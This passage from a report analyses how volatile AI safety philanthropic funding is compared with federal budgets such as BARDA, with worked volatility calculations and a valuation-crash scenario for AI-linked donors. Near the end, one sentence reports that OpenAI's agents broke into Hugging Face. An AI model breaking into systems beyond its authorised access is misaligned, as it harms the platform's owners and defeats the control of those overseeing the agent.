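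CAISI's purpose has also become broader than AI safety. NIST says the extra money for 2027 would speed up AI innovation and promote the worldwide use of American AI. If CAISI's budget grows, only part of it might count as money for reducing severe risks, and the published total doesn't show how much.

The UK institute is much larger. The British government's 2025 Spending Review gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The review set day-to-day budgets for three years and investment budgets for four, so an even split would come to £80 million or £60 million a year. Neither figure is a real yearly budget, and entering an even split would make the institute's volatility zero by construction.

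The institute's actual spending is hard to separate from the rest of the government's. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so it doesn't publish its own accounts. DSIT's total spending isn't a reliable proxy because the department keeps absorbing other bodies, including the Government Cyber Directorate in June 2025, and was due to absorb the UK Space Agency in April 2026.

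The British fiscal year runs from April to March, so even exact figures would each span parts of two US fiscal years. Changes in the institute's funding are best calculated in pounds, because converting each year's budget to dollars at that year's exchange rate would add currency movements to the measured volatility, even though the institute pays most of its staff in pounds.

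## AI safety funding and federal budgets compared

No field-wide total uses the same definition for four consecutive years, so the comparison must use single funders and single federal programs. The only pair with figures for the same four consecutive years is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and BARDA, the federal body that pays for medical products against pandemics and attacks. From 2023 to 2026, SFF's yearly total was about twelve times as volatile as BARDA's regular budget. Some reasonable choices in the calculation shrink that ratio a lot, and two choices make BARDA more volatile than SFF.

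### Matching rules

Both series should describe the same stage of funding.

| Private series | Federal match | What both show |
|---|---|---|
| Award-date series | Obligations, or budget authority if obligations are missing | Money in the year somebody promises it |
| Spread series | Outlays | Roughly, money in the year it becomes available to spend |

Obligations match award dates better than budget authority does, because an agency can delay committing money that Congress has provided. The BARDA series consists of budget authority, so it may look steadier than the agency's actual commitments.

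The federal and private series should also cover the same years. A federal series that includes the Covid-19 pandemic and a private one that starts afterwards would show different volatility even if both kinds of funding were equally volatile over the same period.

Both series also need the same price index, or none. Adjusting for inflation changes each log change by a simple subtraction:

**Real log change = log change in current dollars − ln(1 + inflation)**

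The calculations here use current dollars. Adjusting for inflation of 3 percent every year would lower every log change by the same amount and leave volatility unchanged, but it could change the largest fall. For example, BARDA's budget was flat in 2025, which would be a real cut of about 3 percent.

The federal fiscal year starts three months before the calendar year. The cleanest way to align the two is to sort private grants by award date into years that run from October to September. The cutoff can shift a lot of money between years. SFF published its main 2026 round on September 30, the last day of fiscal 2026. Publishing it a day later would have moved $63 million into fiscal 2027.

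When only yearly private totals exist, an analyst can blend the federal years instead:

**Calendar-year budget = ¾ × same fiscal year + ¼ × next fiscal year**

For BARDA in 2025, that gives ¾ × $1,015 million + ¼ × $1,050 million, or about $1,024 million. But averaging two budgets smooths the series, which by itself lowers BARDA's 2023–2025 volatility from 0.05 to 0.03. SFF's chart gives only yearly totals, so the main comparison keeps each series in its original fiscal or calendar year, despite the three-month mismatch.

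### SFF and BARDA, step by step

SFF's totals for 2023 to 2026 are $33 million, $41 million, $35 million and $64 million. The three year-to-year log changes average 0.221.

| Year | Total | Ratio to previous year | Log change | Distance from average | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $41m | 1.24 | 0.217 | −0.004 | 0.000 |
| 2025 | $35m | 0.85 | −0.158 | −0.379 | 0.144 |
| 2026 | $64m | 1.83 | 0.604 | 0.383 | 0.146 |

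The squares add up to 0.290. Dividing by 2 (one less than the number of changes) gives 0.145, and the square root of that is the volatility, 0.38. The largest fall is from $41 million to $35 million, or 15 percent. With three changes, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.52 to 6.28 times the measured value, or 0.20 to 2.39.

BARDA's regular budget rose from $950 million to $1,015 million, stayed there for a year, and then rose to $1,050 million. Its log changes are 0.066, 0 and 0.034, which give a volatility of 0.033 with an interval of 0.02 to 0.21.

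The table also includes every other series with enough years of data. LTFF, the small-grants fund, gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, so the calculation uses $5.5 million for both 2023 and 2024. The fixed group combines Coefficient Giving, SFF and LTFF.

| Series | Years | Volatility | 95% interval | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFF | 2023–2026 | 0.38 | 0.20 to 2.39 | 15% |
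| LTFF, payout chart | 2023–2026 | 0.95 | 0.50 to 6.00 | 78% |
| LTFF, public database | 2023–2026 | 0.77 | 0.40 to 4.84 | 87% |
| Coefficient Giving, own count | 2024–2026 | 0.22 | 0.10 to 7.00 | None |
| Fixed group | 2024–2026 | 0.30 | 0.13 to 9.50 | None |
| BARDA, regular budget | 2023–2026 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.21 | None |
| BARDA, regular budget | 2017–2026 | 0.09 to 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.28 | None |

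The volatility figures for Coefficient and the fixed group are each based on two year-to-year changes, and their intervals are so wide that they rule out almost nothing. Coefficient's figure also depends on a forecast that it will give $1 billion in 2026. If it gave $1.2 billion instead, its volatility would be 0.35. If it gave $733 million, its giving would have grown at the same rate in both years, and its volatility would be zero.

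Volatility for BARDA's longer series is given as a range because the 2022 budget is missing. BARDA's funding grew 59 percent between 2021 and 2023. Assuming the 2022 budget was between the 2021 and 2023 budgets, volatility is lowest (0.09) if the growth was equal in both years and highest (0.15) if it all came in one year.

NASA's planetary defense program, the PHEP grants to health departments, and Cooperative Threat Reduction have too few comparable years of data to calculate volatility. PHEP funding fell 26 percent between 2003 and 2020. SFF's funding fell by a smaller percentage, but in a single year.

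The intervals are wide, but the difference in volatility between SFF and BARDA is still large enough to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. With three changes in each series, one volatility has to be about 6.2 times the other to reach that level, and SFF's is 11.5 times BARDA's. BARDA's longer series has more changes, which lowers the threshold to about 2.5. SFF's volatility is between 2.6 and 4.3 times that of the longer series, so the difference is still significant, but only barely at the bottom of that range. The test is less reliable than the 5 percent level suggests because public budgets have heavy tails.

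### Changing one choice at a time

| Choice | SFF | BARDA | More volatile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 2023–2026 | 0.38 | 0.03 | SFF |
| Stop at 2025 | 0.27 | 0.05 | SFF |
| Replace 2025 with steady growth from 2024 to 2026 | 0.003 | 0.03 | BARDA |
| Add SFF's three pending rounds | 0.43 to 0.47 | 0.03 | SFF |
| Leave out Moskovitz's money in 2026 | 0.19 | 0.03 | SFF |
| Spread all money over two years, 2024–2026 | 0.17 | 0.01 | SFF |
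| Assume BARDA never committed a tenth of its 2025 budget | 0.38 | 0.13 | SFF |
| Use BARDA's 2018–2021 budgets, without supplementals | 0.38 | 0.03 | SFF |
| Use BARDA's 2018–2021 budgets, with supplementals | 0.38 | 1.92 | BARDA |

Emergency money makes the biggest difference. With the Covid-19 supplementals included, BARDA's funding is five times as volatile as SFF's. BARDA's regular budget in 2023 was 96 percent below its 2021 total with supplementals, a far larger drop than any in the private series. This comparison breaks the rule of using the same years for both sides, since SFF's series starts after the pandemic, and it counts federal emergency money but not one-time private gifts.

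Leaving out 2025 reverses the ranking for a worse reason, which is that it hides a fall and a rebound in SFF's giving. SFF gave $35 million that year, when steady growth would have put it at $51 million. An analyst who filled in the missing year with a smooth line would conclude that SFF was about nine times steadier than BARDA. The lower end of BARDA's range comes from filling in its missing 2022 budget the same way, so it is a minimum rather than a best guess.

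All of SFF's growth in 2026 came from Moskovitz joining as a second funder. Without his $29 million, SFF would have given about $35 million again, and its volatility would be half as large. The ratio to BARDA would fall to 5.7, just under the 6.2 needed for statistical significance, so the significant result depends on his joining that year. Including his money makes sense for measuring what SFF's applicants experienced, but probably not for measuring how steadily an established donor gives.

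The two-year spread assumes that every SFF grant lasts two years, which is a guess. It cuts SFF's volatility by two thirds (from 0.54 for the same years) and BARDA's by about half. BARDA's outlays would be the proper comparison, but the spread series instead divides each appropriation over the two years it is usually available. The ranking stays the same because both series are spread the same way. Coefficient's funding can't be spread yet because that would require comparable totals from before 2024.

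The row with uncommitted money is hypothetical, but the risk is real. According to Associated Press' *Trump administration has cut or frozen $177 billion in grants* (2026), a nonprofit and a group of researchers used federal spending data to trace up to $177 billion in disrupted grants since January 2025, which they put at nearly 10 percent of federal discretionary spending. Health was among the areas that lost most. Courts have ruled against some of the cuts. These figures don't show that BARDA lost money, but if it had failed to commit a tenth of its budget in 2025 alone, its volatility would be four times the enacted figure, and the difference from SFF would no longer pass the test.

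Removing Coefficient Giving doesn't affect the SFF comparison, but it raises the fixed group's volatility from 0.30 to 0.59. The group's total never falls when Coefficient is included, but the combined total for SFF and LTFF, the two remaining funders, falls 22 percent in 2025. Any claim that funding for the field has risen steadily is therefore mostly about Coefficient.

That foundation in turn depends heavily on Tuna and Moskovitz. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post by Coefficient staff, forecasts about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from the couple's Good Ventures, plus more from other donors. Other donors matter more than they used to. Tuna writes on the website of Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy, that Coefficient directed over $200 million from donors other than the couple in 2025. That amount covers all causes and is roughly a fifth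 of the foundation's giving that year.

### Are small budgets always less steady?

SFF gave an average of $43 million a year, and BARDA received an average of $1,008 million a year. A critic could argue that small budgets vary more regardless of who funds them, because one large grant or canceled project is a bigger share of the total. If so, the comparison mainly reflects budget size and is weak evidence about private funding.

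Simple arithmetic suggests how much size could explain. If a budget consists of many equal parts that vary independently, quadrupling the number of parts halves the volatility:

**Volatility ratio due to size = √(larger budget ÷ smaller budget)**

BARDA's budget is about 23 times SFF's. If volatility falls with the square root of budget size, that difference would make SFF about 4.8 times as volatile as BARDA. SFF is 11.5 times as volatile, which would leave a factor of 2.4 unexplained. Without Moskovitz's 2026 money, SFF would be 5.7 times as volatile, and size would explain a factor of 5.3, or nearly all of the difference.

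However, the parts of a budget aren't really independent. Until 2026, SFF's money came mainly from Jaan Tallinn, who could halve all of its grants with one decision, and making hundreds of grants instead of dozens wouldn't reduce that risk. Congress can do the same to BARDA. The square-root rule therefore probably overstates how much size reduces volatility.

Small federal budget lines would be a better test. The only one available here is NASA's NEO Surveyor telescope, whose enacted budget fell by as much as 37 percent in 2023, more than twice SFF's worst fall. That supports the critic, although the cost of building a telescope is supposed to vary from year to year. Comparing SFF with several grant programs of $30 million to $60 million a year over the same four years would be more informative than any formula.

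Coefficient is a useful comparison because it expects to be about BARDA's size in 2026. Over 2024 to 2026, its volatility was about nine times BARDA's, and the difference in average size explains a factor of only 1.4. But Coefficient's total never fell, and all of its volatility comes from growing faster in the second year than in the first.

### Is fast growth a kind of instability?

Grantees would hardly complain about a funder that doubles its giving and then nearly triples it, but volatility counts the acceleration against it.

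*AI safety philanthropic capital*, a scenario model by the forum user PierreChuzeville (2026), projects that yearly AI safety funding could jump from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stay roughly flat until 2035. The model rests on many uncertain assumptions and is not meant as a forecast. The projected series has a volatility of about 1.0, nearly three times SFF's, even though funding never falls.

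Downside deviation avoids the objection because it counts only falls. It is zero for both Coefficient and BARDA, 0.09 for SFF, and 0.88 for LTFF, based on LTFF's payout chart. By this measure, the largest private funder has been as steady as the federal program. The claim that private money is less steady therefore rests on SFF's single fall of 15 percent and on LTFF, a fund that was shrinking and then closed.

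Growth can also cause problems. In PierreChuzeville's model, the field could responsibly use only $0.92 billion of the $6.84 billion available in 2028, and about $20 billion would pile up unspent by 2032. Organizations that hire expecting growth to continue also have a problem when it stops, even if no funder cuts a grant. So it makes sense to report both volatility, which measures how hard the total is to plan around, and downside deviation, which measures how much money was lost.

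### Losses inside a rising total

In 2025 the fixed group's total rose 81 percent, while LTFF's giving fell by more than three quarters. LTFF was so small by comparison that leaving it out would raise the group's growth only to 85 percent.

Manifund reports that LTFF made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024 and 20 in 2025. Many had gone to individuals and new projects, which couldn't easily get a multi-million-dollar grant from Coefficient instead. BlueDot Impact has made about 1,250 similar fast grants in 2026, but by the end of 2025 it had made only 27, worth $12,012 in total. Manifund's own platform funded 144 projects in 2025, and some of LTFF's former applicants may have found money there.

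A simple way to make such losses visible is to add up the decreases separately:

**Gross cuts = sum of all decreases ÷ last year's total**

In 2025, SFF's funding fell by $6 million and LTFF's by about $4.3 million, which together equal 5 percent of what the group gave in 2024. This figure understates the effect on LTFF's applicants because it counts only each funder's total.

Calculating gross cuts by grantee would be better. Suppose ten labs receive $1 million each, and the next year five of them receive $2 million and the other five nothing. The total hasn't changed, so its volatility is zero, but gross cuts are 50 percent of the first year's total. An analyst could use the public grant lists to calculate gross cuts for recipients of several grants, after spreading each grant over its term.

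A steady federal total can also hide cuts to individual recipients. PHEP received $735 million in both 2025 and 2026, but some of its 62 health departments may have received less in the second year.

### Donors who depend on the same companies

Many donors' wealth now depends on how investors value AI companies. This risk has grown quickly, so past swings in funding are a poor guide to it.

In the interview *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected roughly $40 billion a year in new giving, using a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff estimates that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If donors spent 10 percent of that each year, annual giving would rise by $37 billion. The figure covers every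 cause, and AI safety would get an unknown share of it. Berger said that Coefficient has "basically no idea" what this will bring, since Anthropic's donors are separate individuals.

The projection is proportional to share prices. If the shares lost 80 percent of their value, the $370 billion would fall to $74 billion, and the $37 billion a year would fall to $7.4 billion.

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offer price was $83 a share. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* gives an opening price of $111.50 and a first-day close of $97.17. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* reports that the shares were at $82.78 five days after the listing. That was 26 percent below the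 opening price and 15 percent below the first-day close, and the 15 percent fall is as large as the worst yearly fall in SFF's record. One week of trading doesn't predict a company's future, and Facebook also fell below its offer price within days of listing in 2012.

Such price changes create a new problem in recording gifts of shares. An employee's pledge of one million shares to a charity would have been worth $111.5 million at the opening price and $82.8 million five days later. The charity might not receive the shares for months, because Anthropic lets insiders sell in stages tied to its earnings announcements. Only valuing the shares on the day the charity sells them gives the amount it can spend.

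In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund founder Austin Chen asks how likely it is that Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading labs will lose something like 80 percent of their valuation or revenue within two years. He wrote the questions in October for a strategy meeting. One commenter got an answer of 10 percent from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher. Chen also asks how exposed AI safety funding is to such a crash. He suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, like lab employees and the OpenAI Foundation, have a lot of wealth that depends on AI.

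Nobody has published those donors' portfolios, so a scenario has to assume their exposure. Suppose each donor gives a fixed percentage of their wealth every year:

**New giving = old giving × (1 − share of wealth in AI × fall in AI valuations)**

The table applies this to Manifund's expected totals for 2026, in millions of dollars, with an assumed 80 percent fall in valuations. The exposures are invented, though the OpenAI Foundation's wealth does consist largely of its OpenAI stake.

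| Donor or fund | Expected in 2026 | Assumed share of wealth in AI | After the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 1,000 | 50% | 600 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 250 | 100% | 50 |
| SFF | 64 | 50% | 38 |
| Lightcone Commons | 45 | 50% | 27 |
| All others | 493 | 0% | 493 |
| **Total** | **1,852** | | **1,208** |

The field loses 35 percent of its funding in one step. It would lose 22 percent if only Coefficient's donors lost money, and 11 percent if only the OpenAI Foundation did. The result depends on the assumption that 50 percent of the wealth behind the three funds is in AI. At 25 percent the loss is 23 percent, and at 100 percent it is 59 percent. Assuming zero for everyone else is optimistic, because Longview Philanthropy's clients and others may also hold AI shares. If half of their wealth were in AI, the field would lose 45 percent. Astralis Foundation may be one of the safer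 sources, since it takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

Donors don't have to give a fixed percentage. Tuna writes that she and Moskovitz are approaching a rate of giving that would eventually spend their whole fortune, and donors with that plan could keep grants steady through a crash and run out of money sooner. For example, a hypothetical $20 billion fortune that earns nothing and pays out $2 billion a year would last ten years, or six after a 40 percent loss. Coefficient could also protect AI safety by cutting other causes, since AI safety is only about half of the $2 billion it is on track to give in 2026. It could equally cut AI safety to protect the other causes.

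One of Chen's commenters suggests that a crash might not matter much, because AI safety funding would be less valuable if AI progress had stalled. This argument holds only if a stall causes the crash. The Straits Times lists competition from cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, among the risks to Anthropic's share price. If Anthropic lost customers to those models, its valuation could collapse while AI kept improving, and safety researchers would lose funding even though they had as much work to do.

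TNW argues that if Coefficient's next donors owe their wealth to AI companies, funding for independent scrutiny of those companies will rise and fall with the companies' share prices. Its example is Redwood Research, which helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and whose largest known grants come from Coefficient.

The yearly totals contain almost no information about this risk. In 2025, SFF's giving fell while Coefficient's doubled, which might suggest that the two move independently, but in 2026 both rose sharply. The correlation between their changes is exactly +1, but this is uninformative because a correlation calculated from only two pairs of changes can only be +1 or -1.

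A longer record would not necessarily include a crash. A 10 percent chance of a crash in two years is about 5 percent a year. At that rate, a series of three yearly changes would contain no crash 85 percent of the time, and a series of eight would contain none 66 percent of the time. BARDA's budget has its own rare risks, such as Congress deciding to halve it, but a fall in Anthropic's share price would not automatically cut an appropriation.
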